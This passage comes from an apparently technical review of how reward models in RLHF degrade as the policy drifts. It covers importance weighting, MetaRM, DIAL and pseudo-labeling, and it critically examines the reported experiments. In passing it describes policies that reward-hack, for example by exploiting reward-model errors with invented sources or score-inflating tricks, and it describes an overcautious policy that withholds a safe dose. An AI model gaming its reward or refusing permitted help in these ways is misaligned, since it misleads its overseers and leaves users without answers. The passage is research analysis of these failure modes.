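The first row averages three complete runs, and each of the others comes from a single run. On the summaries, standard training and the three-round method both used 300,000 generated responses, so the gain there doesn't come from a longer run. The method also did better when GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, replaced the gold model as labeler and judge, scoring 62.9% with two rounds and 70.4% with three, compared with 57.0% for standard training. It adds little computing time. Standard training took 549 minutes on eight GPUs, and the three-round method took 653, including about 20 to compute the weights.

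The improvements are large on summaries and modest on the chatbot task. But they are improvements in the policy's quality, and the method changes several things besides the weights.

### How much of the gain comes from the weights?

Ackermann and colleagues tested some of these changes separately, using Pythia 1B on summaries and one random seed. Standard training reached 59.6%, and restarting the value network raised this to 60.0%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three.

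Moving the reference therefore accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained in two rounds, or 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained in three, leaving 1.1 or 4.2 points for everything else. In the three-run experiment, the standard deviation between runs was 1.7 to 2.9 points, so one seed isn't enough to establish a difference this small.

The remainder may not come from the weights either. A retrained reward model has partly different random errors, so a policy that has learned to exploit the first model's mistakes may no longer be rewarded for some of them. Reward models often disagree after the policy has shifted, so this effect could be substantial. Running all three rounds with every weight set to 1 would test this, but the published ablation doesn't include that run.

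A test of different exponents also gives little sign that the weights matter. With two rounds and $\alpha = 1$, which switches relative weighting off, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for standard training. The correction is far stronger at 0.03, where a weight of 22,000 becomes 1.35, than at 0.001, but the win rates show no trend. If reweighting caused most of the improvement, we would expect a stronger correction to change the win rate consistently, though its benefit and its extra variance could conceivably cancel out.

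The best evidence for the weights themselves comes from Ackermann and colleagues' toy experiment with two-dimensional actions. With unflattened weights, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, while standard training stagnated. The reward model was too small to be accurate everywhere, and the weights focused its training on the regions where accuracy mattered. In two dimensions, the old and new policies also overlap enough for exact weights to work, but neither condition clearly holds for text.

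Two papers from 2026 add evidence, but neither is an independent replication because both come largely from the same research group. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested the moving reference on its own, with no reweighting and no retraining of the reward model. On the same summarization task with the same gold model, it raised Pythia 1B from 62.2% to 78.1%, higher than the full reweighting method had reached. The comparison isn't exact, because they used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and tuned the penalty's strength. Pythia 2.8B and Qwen 0.5B also improved substantially (68.5% to 76.4% and 54.1% to 70.2%), but Qwen 1.5B went from 82.5% to 82.0%.

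In both papers, moving the reference worked better than any of the weaker fixed KL penalties tested, so its benefit does not seem to come only from weakening the penalty. This is despite the fact that, in theory, the best policy after $i$ moves is the same as the best policy under a fixed reference with the penalty divided by $i$.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues offer another explanation. After each move, the score rises quickly and then levels off. If training continues, the policy settles into a region where small changes to its parameters barely affect the score. Using gold labels, they found that the reward model's loss on current outputs fell during this phase, although the reward model hadn't changed. The policy had moved to outputs that the reward model scored more accurately. This could also explain much of the improvement in the 2025 experiments, even if the reward model was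 not corrected.

In the other paper, Ono and colleagues tested the 2025 method in a harder setting, with a reward model trained on about 116,000 pairs. Standard training of Pythia 1B ended at 21.0%, and adding the method raised this to 57.6% in a single run. The standard runs had peaked at 55.8% before collapsing, so the method prevented a collapse, but stopping standard training at its peak would have worked almost as well. Ono and colleagues' own method, which gives less influence to responses whose scores depend on small details of the reward model, reached 60.0% without retraining. Combining the two methods gave 62.3%. The researchers didn't test the moving reference and the weights separately.

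### Reweighting without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the old comparisons, without a reward model. Its scores can still become unreliable as training proceeds. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) applies importance weights to this problem.

An earlier method, Weighted Preference Optimization (*WPO*, 2024), uses a simpler weight, proportional to each pair's probability under the current policy. The weight doesn't include the old policy's probability, so a developer can use the method on comparisons of unknown origin. But Ackermann and colleagues show that it corrects for drift only if the old policy gave every response the same probability.

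For example, suppose one response had a probability of 2% under the old policy and still does, while another has risen from 0.1% to 1%. The first is 20 times as common as the second in the old data, but the current policy produces it only twice as often. The correct weights, 1 and 10, restore the ratio of 2. Weighting by current probability instead raises the ratio from 20 to 40, because the first response is already more common in the data and also gets twice the weight.

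The heuristic may still be useful. In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, it raised DPO's win rate on Pythia 1B summaries from 43.7% to 47.0%. It was ahead in only three of their six settings, and 3 points behind on the chatbot task with Qwen, although they call the improvement consistent. *WPO* reports its best results from mixing old comparisons with ones that include the current policy's outputs.

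### Behavior that the old data lack

Reweighting can only change how much existing judgments count, and a finite set of old pairs may include no judgment of something the current policy does often.

Suppose the old policy cited an invented source in 1 of every 10 million responses, and the current policy does so in half of its responses because the reward model gives them higher scores. Three-quarters of the current policy's pairs then contain at least one invented source, but there is about a 95% chance that none of the 278,496 old pairs does. In that case, if nothing else about the policy has changed, every old pair gets the same weight, 0.25, and the weighted reward model is identical to the unweighted one, so it still gives higher scores to responses with invented sources.

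In the other 5% of cases, an invented source appears, usually in just one pair. That pair gets a weight of about 2.5 million, which is 97% of the total weight. A single person's choice, which might be a mistake, would decide almost everything the reward model learns. The weighted loss is still unbiased, because it is far too low in most datasets and enormous in a few, and these errors average out. Flattening would keep the pair from dominating by reducing its weight to about 1.01, but the reward model would then learn almost nothing from it about invented sources.

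The weights can still show when the old data cover the new outputs poorly. If coverage is good, exact weights average about 1. Here they average 0.25, which means the old pairs represent only a quarter of what the policy now produces. A developer can compute this average without any labels. A low average is a reason to collect new judgments, but it can't replace them because it doesn't show whether the responses missing from the old data are good or bad.

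### Estimating the ratio from unlabeled outputs

Unlabeled outputs become useful when the old policy's probabilities are unknown. Ackermann and colleagues list the need for these probabilities as a limitation of their method. Preference data often combine responses from several models, some of them available only through a commercial service that doesn't reveal probabilities. The old policy's probability is the denominator of each weight, so without it a developer can't compute the weights but may be able to estimate them from example outputs.

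According to *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026), the dominant approach is to estimate the ratio directly, without first estimating the two distributions. One way is to train a classifier to tell old outputs from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If it gives a response probability $c$ of being new, then

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)} \approx \frac{c}{1-c}.$$

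If the classifier gives a response an 80% chance of being new, the response gets a ratio of 4. A pair's weight is the product of its two ratios. Training the classifier requires only a record of which policy generated each response, so fresh outputs from the current policy can be used without any human judgment.

Relative weights can also be estimated directly. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) recommends them because plain ratios can grow without limit where old examples are rare. A network $m$ learns to predict the weight by minimizing its average squared error. The true weight is unknown, but expanding the square leaves only averages that a developer can compute from examples, apart from a constant:

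$$\alpha\,E_{\text{old}}[m^2] + (1-\alpha)\,E_{\text{new}}[m^2] - 2\,E_{\text{new}}[m].$$

*Beyond IPS (2026)* uses estimated ratios for a similar problem in online advertising, where companies often record which ads they showed but not the probability of showing each one. It runs several candidate policies on the recorded situations and trains one reward model, weighted toward a mixture of the candidates. A language-model developer could likewise weight old comparisons toward several recent checkpoints at once, which might avoid retraining the reward model for each one.

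Estimating the ratio introduces errors, which are largest where accuracy matters most. After the model has had much more training, a good classifier can recognize nearly every new output by its style. The classifier's probabilities are then close to 0 or 1, where tiny differences change the estimated ratio greatly. A probability of 0.999 implies a ratio of about 1,000, and 0.9999 implies about 10,000. Theory is of limited help. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing work assumes either that the ratio has an upper limit or that it is known exactly.

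A developer could get smaller and steadier weights by comparing only a few features of the outputs, such as length and tone. These weights would correct only for changes in those features. If a policy kept the same length and tone but began to invent sources, for example, the weights would be near 1.

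## Can unlabeled outputs improve the reward model's internal features?

A reward model turns a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers, called its internal features, which a final layer combines into a score. Importance weighting changes how much each old comparison counts. Two other methods, MetaRM and DIAL, use the text of new, unlabeled outputs to adjust the features themselves. MetaRM adjusts them to keep the scores of new outputs far apart, and DIAL adjusts them to make the features of new outputs resemble those of old ones.

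### Spreading the scores apart

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, introduced MetaRM after finding that a reward model gives increasingly similar scores to different responses as the policy changes. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, give the fullest account. For each prompt, they sample $k$ responses from the current policy and measure how far apart the scores are:

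$$J(\theta) = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j} \sigma\big(|R_\theta(s,a_i)-R_\theta(s,a_j)|\big).$$

Each training step first moves the parameters in the direction that raises $J$, which gives temporary parameters $\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla J(\theta)$. It then computes the gradient of the ordinary preference loss on old labeled pairs at $\theta'$, and applies that gradient to the original parameters:

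$$\theta_{\text{next}} = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla \mathcal{L}^{\text{old}}(\theta').$$

The method then discards the temporary parameters. Dou and colleagues argue that it makes the reward model learn more from the old pairs that help it tell new outputs apart.

For a simple reward model, the formula does the reverse and gives less weight to old pairs that agree with the temporary spreading step. If the features are fixed and training changes only the final layer, the gradient from an old pair is proportional to the probability that the reward model gives to the wrong choice. When the gap is 1 in the right direction, that probability is 0.27. It falls to 0.12 if the step widens the gap to 2, and rises to 0.50 if the step narrows the gap to 0.

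Training in this simple case converges when the temporary parameters fit the old labels best. The developer keeps the parameters from just before the spreading step, so they separate new outputs slightly less than ordinary training would. A full network may behave differently, and Dou and colleagues report wider score gaps after MetaRM. The method might also help for a reason they don't give. If a reward model overvalues length, the spreading step exaggerates this, and old pairs in which people preferred the shorter response then have more influence on training.

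### Why spread isn't accuracy

The measure $J$ depends on the size of each gap but not its direction. Suppose a policy writes answers of 100, 200 and 300 words, and people prefer the shortest. A reward model that gives one point per 100 words ranks every pair wrongly, while one that subtracts a point per 100 words ranks every pair correctly, yet both have a $J$ of 0.52. Multiplying all the scores by 10 would raise $J$ without changing any ranking.

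Scores that move closer together may even be right, because policy training often makes responses more alike, and a good reward model should give nearly identical responses nearly the same score. Dou and colleagues computed an index of similarity across test outputs. On harmlessness prompts, it was 0.07 for the initial policy and 0.47 for the policy from standard training.

### Results of MetaRM

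The experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, for both conversation and summaries. In each round, the researchers adapted the reward model to the latest policy's outputs and then trained the policy again. People compared the results with the initial policy's responses on 100 prompts per task and preferred the trained policy this often:

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
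|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 44% | 54% |
| 2 | 63% | 65% | 57% |
| 3 | 72% | 69% | 63% |
| 4 | 68% | 65% | 77% |
| 5 | – | – | 69% |

GPT-4's judgments were similar. In its best round, MetaRM also beat standard RLHF in the human comparisons, by 58% to 18% on harmlessness, 67% to 5% on helpfulness and 54% to 27% on summaries; the rest were ties. With only 100 prompts, a win rate of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the small declines in the last rounds could be due to chance.

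These are large improvements in the policy, but they may not come from the spreading step. The best results came after three or four rounds of policy training, and the comparison with standard RLHF doesn't separate the effect of MetaRM from that of the extra rounds. A better control would run the same number of rounds and retrain the reward model on the old pairs in the ordinary way.

Dou and colleagues measured reward model accuracy only on held-out pairs from the old data, where MetaRM did about as well as ordinary training. On new outputs, they measured only the spread of scores. An earlier version of the work, *MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), reports that the reward kept rising in the fourth round while perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is, fluctuated. The researchers concluded that the reward might no longer be reliable by then, and that they still needed GPT-4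 or people to decide when to stop.

### Making new outputs look like old ones

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) takes a different approach, called DIAL. It aims for domain-invariant features, whose distribution is the same for labeled old data and unlabeled new data. A rule the reward model learns from the old labels should then carry over to the new outputs.

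DIAL adds a second final layer, called a critic, to the reward model. The critic $d$ assigns a number to each response and learns to make the average as different as possible between old and new outputs. A penalty keeps its slope close to 1, since otherwise it could enlarge the difference just by multiplying its outputs. The largest difference it can reach estimates the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. The features then train to make this difference small while also fitting the old preferences:

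$$\underbrace{\mathcal{L}^{\text{old}}(\theta)}_{\text{preference loss}} \;+\; \gamma\,\underbrace{\max_{d}\big(E_{\text{old}}[d]-E_{\text{new}}[d]\big)}_{\text{domain loss}}.$$

The weight $\gamma$ was 0.01 in the experiments. The critic needs to know only which dataset a response came from.

Wu and Choudhury tested the method on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and measured accuracy with labels they had withheld from training. When they trained on English preferences and tested on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1%, about the same as training on labeled translations. When they trained on formally rewritten posts and tested on the original internet posts, accuracy rose from 67.1% to 70.3%. With only 10 labeled safety comparisons and 130,000 unlabeled examples, it rose from 84.5% to 92.0%.

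This is good evidence that unlabeled text can improve a reward model's features. But translating or rewriting a set of answers shouldn't change the share of good ones much, and the 10 safety comparisons were a random sample from the larger set. The old and new data therefore had a similar mix of quality, which is rarely true of a policy's outputs before and after training. In the fourth test, which went from fragments of student arguments to full essays, the mix was not guaranteed to be similar. The rank correlation with human scores rose only from 0.508 to 0.556, compared with 0.855 for a model trained on labeled essays. Wu and Choudhury suggest that the two tasks were too different to align well.

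### The term that unlabeled data can't measure

The standard domain-adaptation bound shows what could go wrong. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that for any classifier $h$ in a given family, leaving aside sampling error,

$$\text{err}_{\text{new}}(h) \;\le\; \text{err}_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,D(\text{old},\text{new}) + \lambda.$$

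For a reward model, $h$ could be the rule that picks the better response in a pair. The middle term, $\tfrac{1}{2}D$, measures the largest difference between how often any two classifiers in the family disagree on old inputs and how often they disagree on new ones. Developers can estimate it without labels. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error on old and new data that any single classifier in the family can achieve.

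To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. On new data, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most $\tfrac{1}{2}D$ more often on new data than on old data, and on old data they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

DIAL's preference loss lowers the first term, and its domain loss aims to lower the second. Neither loss controls $\lambda$, which nobody can calculate without labels for the new outputs. $\lambda$ also depends on the features, so training them to make old and new outputs look alike can raise it.

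*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where $\lambda$ rises from its lowest possible value to a very high one. Old inputs are numbers from −1 to 0 and are positive above −0.5. New inputs are numbers from 1 to 2 and are positive below 1.5. The rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" makes no mistakes on either set, so $\lambda = 0$. Adding 1 to every old number and subtracting 1 from every new one makes the two sets match perfectly, both running from 0 to 1. But numbers above 0.5 are now positive in the old data and negative in the new. Any rule that is right about an old number is wrong about the same new number, so $\lambda = 1$.

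Wu and Choudhury describe a similar risk for DIAL. Suppose the old task is to pick the one vegetable from a list of fruits, and the new task is to pick the one fruit from a list of vegetables. The features could match fruits with vegetables while the reward model learns to reward whatever is not a fruit, which is always right on the old task and always wrong on the new one.

They also prove a bound without $\lambda$, in which the error on new data is at most the old error plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance. But the bound uses the distance between the texts, and DIAL can reduce only the distance between their features. The proof also doesn't account for small changes that reverse a preference. Suppose the reward model correctly scores one medical answer 4 points above another, which counts as an error of 2%. If the policy then changes one digit of a dose and makes the better answer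 dangerous, the scores may hardly change, and the error would then rise to 98%.

### When average quality changes

Matching features causes a further problem when the policy gets better or worse. If the features of old and new outputs have exactly the same distribution, any rule based on those features accepts the same share of each. Suppose 30% of old outputs are good and 70% of new ones are. A rule that makes no mistakes on old outputs accepts 30% of them, so it also accepts 30% of the new ones. It therefore rejects good responses that make up at least 40% of the new outputs.

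Zhao and colleagues prove a more general limit that also covers imperfect matching, but it is looser and shows only that the combined error in this example is at least about 6%. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) calls methods that match features and minimize error on the old data "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ between the old and new data.

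Reward models that compare pairs are less exposed to this problem, because adding a constant to every new score doesn't change how new outputs rank against each other. They can still lose information. Suppose people prefer responses that cite a real source, and the reward model has one yes-or-no feature for this. If 30% of old outputs and 70% of new ones cite a real source, perfect matching allows only 30% of new outputs to have a "yes". Even if all of those do cite a real source, four out of seven new responses that cite one get a "no". The reward model can only guess when comparing these with responses that have no source, so its accuracy on pairs where only one response cites a real source falls from 100% to 71%. A feature with many levels could keep the right order after matching, but neither of DIAL's losses checks the order of new outputs.

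The damage may appear only after some training. When Zhao and colleagues matched features between sets of handwritten and photographed digits, accuracy on the new set rose in fewer than 10 iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the old training data kept improving.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues propose weighting the old outputs so that each class has the same share as in the new outputs, then matching the features of the two sets. Suppose 30% of the old outputs were good, and a reward model accepts 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. If those acceptance rates still hold and the model accepts 59% of new outputs, the new share of good outputs, $q$, satisfies $0.8q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.59$, so $q$ is 70%. Each good old output should then get a weight of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and each bad one a weight of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Their weighted versions of three matching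 methods did better than the originals, especially when the class shares differed widely.

The calculation assumes that the two rates stay the same, which may not hold when the policy drifts. Suppose only half of the new outputs are good, but the policy has learned to get 38% of its bad responses accepted. The reward model then also accepts 0.40 + 0.19 = 59% of the outputs. The calculation would still give a good share of 70%, so overoptimization would look like improvement.

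### DIAL during policy training

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on a changing policy. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 227 prompts from XSTest, a set of questions, some of which a model should answer and others it should refuse. Some sound harmful but aren't, such as how to "kill" a Python process. After each of 20 passes of policy training, they sampled one new response per prompt and adapted the reward model to those responses with both losses. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model judged whether the policy had complied or refused.

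Over three runs, the policy trained with DIAL improved faster than one trained with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. But the researchers didn't report the reward model's accuracy on the new responses. The adapted reward model also had more training than the fixed one, so the gain could come partly from extra training on old preferences. A run with that extra training and no domain loss would separate the two effects.

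The share of correct decisions should rise during such a run, so exact matching is undesirable. The small weight on the domain loss may have kept the matching partial. The task is also unusually narrow, with only two kinds of decision to tell apart, so success there doesn't show that the method would work for general preferences about style, accuracy and helpfulness.

### Other ways to use the text

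*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) trains a reward model to tell the outputs of different policies apart, whereas DIAL tries to remove those differences. The reward model then rewards a policy for being close to a desired one. This training needs no preference labels, but someone must still choose the desired policy.

Matching is easier to justify when developers know that two groups deserve equal rewards. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ only in demographic wording irrelevant to the task. One of its methods matches the average rewards of the responses to each version. Developers can't assume that outputs from two stages of policy training deserve equal rewards, because the later ones are supposed to be better.

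*Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2026) uses meta-learning, the family of techniques behind MetaRM, to decide how to combine old data with new. It trains a small model to estimate the mismatch between old preference data and the current policy, and uses the model to coordinate the generation of new data with training.

Unlabeled outputs can also help before the reward model sees any preferences. *GRAM* (2025) first trains on unlabeled pairs of responses and then on 5,000 labeled comparisons of summaries. Its accuracy was 74.7% when the unlabeled pairs were also summaries, 71.6% when they were a general mixture that included some summaries, and 67.4% when they included none. One version of Reward Learning on Policy also trains features on unlabeled text, using the current policy's outputs. The *GRAM* results measure accuracy directly and don't depend on old and new outputs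 looking alike. But the unlabeled summaries came from an existing set of human comparisons, so they hadn't been optimized to exploit the reward model.

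## What happens when a reward model labels new outputs itself?

A reward model can also fill in the missing judgments by predicting which response in each new pair people would prefer. Developers then train it on some of these predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were human judgments.

### The loop and its threshold

The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Train the reward model on human comparisons.
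2. Use it to predict the preferred response in each unlabeled pair.
3. Keep the confident predictions and discard the rest.
4. Retrain on the human labels and the kept predictions, then return to step 2.

"Confident" means that the predicted probability passes a threshold $\tau$. If $p = \sigma\big(R(s,a_1)-R(s,a_0)\big)$ is the predicted probability that people prefer $a_1$, the rule is

$$\text{pseudo-label} = \begin{cases} a_1 \text{ is better} & \text{if } p \ge \tau,\\ a_0 \text{ is better} & \text{if } p \le 1-\tau,\\ \text{none} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

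A threshold of 0.8 requires a score gap of at least 1.4, and a threshold of 0.99 requires 4.6.

The rule works only if confident predictions are usually right. On a fixed set of preference data, *CAMEL* (2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter judge was much more accurate when it was more confident. But *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* warns that scores can become miscalibrated as the policy changes. If that happens, far more than 20% of the labels that pass a 0.8 threshold could be wrong.

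A pseudo-label always agrees with the reward model's current ranking of a pair, so training on that label alone can only widen the gap between the pair's scores. Any improvement has to show up on other pairs. Suppose the human labels have taught the reward model to recognize correct answers to easy math questions, and those answers also tend to show their steps. Training on confident predictions about easy questions can teach it to give higher scores to clear steps, which helps on harder questions where it can't recognize a correct answer. If the correct answers also happen to be longer, it may learn to give higher scores to length instead. When training on a model's own predictions strengthens its mistakes, the effect is called confirmation bias.

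A strict threshold also has a drawback, because the safest labels change the reward model least. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a pair's influence on training is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the labeled choice. This factor is 0.2 for a pair at a threshold of 0.8 but only 0.001 for one at 0.999.

### Robots with a steady supply of labels

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) used the loop to train simulated robots. A teacher program compared short clips of a robot's behavior using the task's true reward, so it made no mistakes. The reward model learned to give the preferred clip a higher total reward. The unlabeled clips came from a record of the robot's earlier behavior.

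The threshold was 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. The method also cropped the clips at random and kept their labels, on the assumption that the teacher would rank slightly shorter or shifted clips the same way. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) applies a similar idea to text, training for the same judgment when text is reworded without changing its meaning.

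On a window-opening task, the method needed 400 comparisons to perform as well as a robot trained on the true reward. According to an earlier paper, the same algorithm without pseudo-labels or cropping needed 2,500. With equal numbers of comparisons, the method beat that algorithm on all six manipulation tasks. On a walking task with only 100 comparisons, pseudo-labels helped a lot even without cropping.

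The robot's behavior changed throughout training, so the unlabeled clips changed too. But the teacher also kept labeling new clips, and the method chose the ones on which three reward models disagreed most. The pseudo-labels helped the method get more out of these new labels, but the experiments don't show whether pseudo-labels could have replaced them.

### Language models and fixed datasets

*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied the loop to language-model preferences. The researchers combined eight public preference datasets, kept the labels on a small part of the data and hid the rest. They ran three rounds with a threshold of 0.8 and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons.

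| Reward model | Share of labels kept | Accuracy with those labels | After three rounds | With all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 1/4 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 1/16 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |

The loop recovered 76% of the performance difference between training on partial and full labels for Gemma, and 88% for Llama. Some of this gain may come from training again on the retained labels in each round. Gemma's stated probabilities also became more accurate.

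He and colleagues also started from PairRM, a small existing reward model, and gave it no further labels. Its average accuracy rose from 58.0% to 70.1%. Accuracy on safety questions rose from 39.8% to 88.9%, but accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 53.3% to 43.0%. Without labeled test data, a developer could not have known that the model had improved on safety questions and worsened on difficult chat questions.

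He and colleagues caution that a weak initial reward model may produce bad labels that spread errors through later rounds. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) reran the method with only 611 labeled comparisons and measured how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the resulting policy to a reference, after correcting for length. The win rate was 14.9% with both Mistral and Llama 3, while direct preference optimization on the same comparisons gave 17.0% with Mistral and 12.1% with Llama 3. With ten times as many comparisons, the method again did worse than direct preference optimization with Mistral and better with Llama 3, so a shortage of labels can't fully explain the mixed results.

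Lee and colleagues' new method labels single responses. It finds the score that best separates preferred from rejected responses in the labeled comparisons, then labels each new response by whether it scores above or below that point. With 611 labeled comparisons and 20,786 unlabeled answers, the method reached 26.7% with Mistral. Their theorem gives conditions under which one score separates all the preferred responses from all the rejected ones. For 611 comparisons and 95% confidence, the two groups' average scores would have to be about nine standard deviations apart. That is unrealistic, so the support for the method comes from its experiments. The unlabeled answers came from a dataset meant for imitation, so much of the benefit may come from imitating good answers.

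None of these experiments tests policy drift. He and colleagues drew their labeled and unlabeled pairs from the same collection for Gemma and Llama, and Lee and colleagues used existing answers. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) makes artificial pairs by slightly altering the internal features of labeled ones, rather than using new outputs.

### Labels for the trained policy's outputs

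In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) come much closer to the problem of drift. They first ran standard RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with 10,000 labeled comparisons. Without collecting new human labels, they then sampled ten responses per prompt from the trained policy, used them to retrain the reward model, and trained a new policy from the original starting point.

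One variant trains the reward model's features without assigning any pseudo-labels. It takes two responses to the same prompt, summarizes their features as $z_1$ and $z_2$, and adds this loss to the usual one on human comparisons:

$$-I(z_1;z_2) + D(z_1,z_2).$$

$I$ measures how much information one summary gives about the other, and $D$ measures how much their distributions differ. Minimizing the loss keeps what the two responses have in common and drops the rest as superficial. But two responses to the same prompt are only sure to share its subject, and a reward model has to tell them apart, so it's unclear why this should make its rankings more accurate. Extra layers compute the summaries, so the features below those layers can still keep the differences.

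The other variant clusters the ten responses by meaning. Two responses belong together if a separate language model judges that each implies the other. If the largest cluster contains at least five of the ten, the method labels that cluster's highest-scoring response as preferred and a random response from outside the cluster as rejected. Otherwise it skips the prompt.

On AlpacaFarm, a set of 805 instructions, human judges preferred the standard policy's responses to a reference model's 55.1% of the time. The figure was 56.5% for the feature variant and 57.4% for the clustering variant. These gains are small, and each figure has a standard error of about 1.8 points even if people judged all 805 instructions. Lang and colleagues took the 55.1% from an earlier paper, so different people may have judged the standard policy.

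They compared several ways of making pseudo-labels, using prompted language models in place of human annotators both to check the labels and to judge the policies:

| Source of pseudo-labels | Label accuracy | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | – | 46.8% |
| The policy judges two of its responses | 52% | 46.0% |
| The reward model ranks two responses | 56% | 48.9% |
| Clustering, all prompts | 55% | 48.7% |
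| Clustering, large clusters only | 59% | 50.2% |

Clustering alone made the labels no more accurate than ranking two responses with the reward model. Skipping prompts without a large cluster did improve accuracy, but 41% of the labels were still wrong.

Such poor labels may have helped partly because they favored longer responses. The preferred responses averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449, and Lang and colleagues describe the new policies' answers as more comprehensive. Lee and colleagues note that language-model judges often favor long answers regardless of quality.

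*West-of-N* (2024) uses a simpler way to get more reliable labels, which is to sample several responses from the policy and pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. If quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, the reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, but about 97% of pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten responses.

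That calculation fails if the policy has found a flaw in the reward model. If one response in ten uses a trick that greatly raises its score, about 65% of sets of ten contain at least one such response, and the reward model will nearly always rank it best.

### Why did a reimplementation do worse?

Ackermann and colleagues tested the clustering variant as a baseline for their reweighting method, with the same gold reward model as labeler and judge.

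| Task and policy | Standard training | Clustering variant |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 ± 2.7% | 57.1 ± 9.7% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 80.5% | 72.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 23.6% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 1.5B | 66.1% | 60.8% |

Chance may explain part of this. The first row averages three runs, but the clustering variant's results varied so much across them that the 5.8-point difference is inconclusive. The other rows come from single runs, so the 2.3-point gain on the chatbot task is also weak evidence. Still, the variant did worse in three of the four settings.

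Lang and colleagues' original reward model had far more room for improvement. Ackermann and colleagues trained theirs on 278,496 comparisons, about 28 times as many, and their gold model's labels had no random noise. Adding labels that are wrong 41% of the time could easily make such a reward model worse. Ackermann and colleagues also reused prompts from the labeled data, whereas Lang and colleagues used a separate set, so Ackermann and colleagues' pseudo-labels probably contained less new information.

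Other differences could matter. Ackermann and colleagues found no public code and wrote their own version. They required clusters of only four responses, which they say worked slightly better than five. On summaries, they trained the clustering variant on 200,000 generated responses and the standard policy on 300,000. They also limited chatbot responses to 106 tokens, which left less to gain from longer answers.

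The most basic problem is that the method assumes the most common answer is the best one. This is reasonable for a question with one right answer, since there are usually more ways to be wrong than right, but much less reasonable for summaries. Suppose five of ten summaries say only that a couple are arguing about money, while the other five each add a different important detail. The vague summaries imply one another and form the largest cluster, so the method labels a vague summary as better than a detailed one.

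Lang and colleagues found that the method tends to skip open-ended prompts, such as a request for a short biography of a scientist. A question such as why the sky is blue passes the threshold. Skipping open-ended prompts avoids some bad labels, but the method then adds few labels for the tasks that most need a reward model.

Policy training can also make a bad answer the most common one. Suppose the reward model overvalues caution, and the policy has learned to answer a question about a safe dose by telling the user to ask a doctor. If seven of ten responses do this and three give the correct dose, the method labels the unhelpful answer as preferred. The cluster is large because the reward model has already rewarded that answer, so its size isn't independent evidence of quality.

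The assumption can't explain every result, however. On the same chatbot task, the clustering variant helped Pythia and hurt Qwen.

### Keeping track of doubt

A threshold treats every label that passes it as certain. In *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), a study of reward models for music, a model trained on pseudo-labels became overconfident on real preferences: its loss rose sharply while its accuracy changed little. The researchers then used label smoothing, which replaces a target of 100% with a lower one. With a target of 95%, for example, training stops widening the gap between two outputs' scores at about 2.9. After further training on real preferences, accuracy on musical quality was 77.8% with smoothing and 75.2% without. The researchers also shortened the pseudo-label training, so smoothing may not account for all of the improvement.

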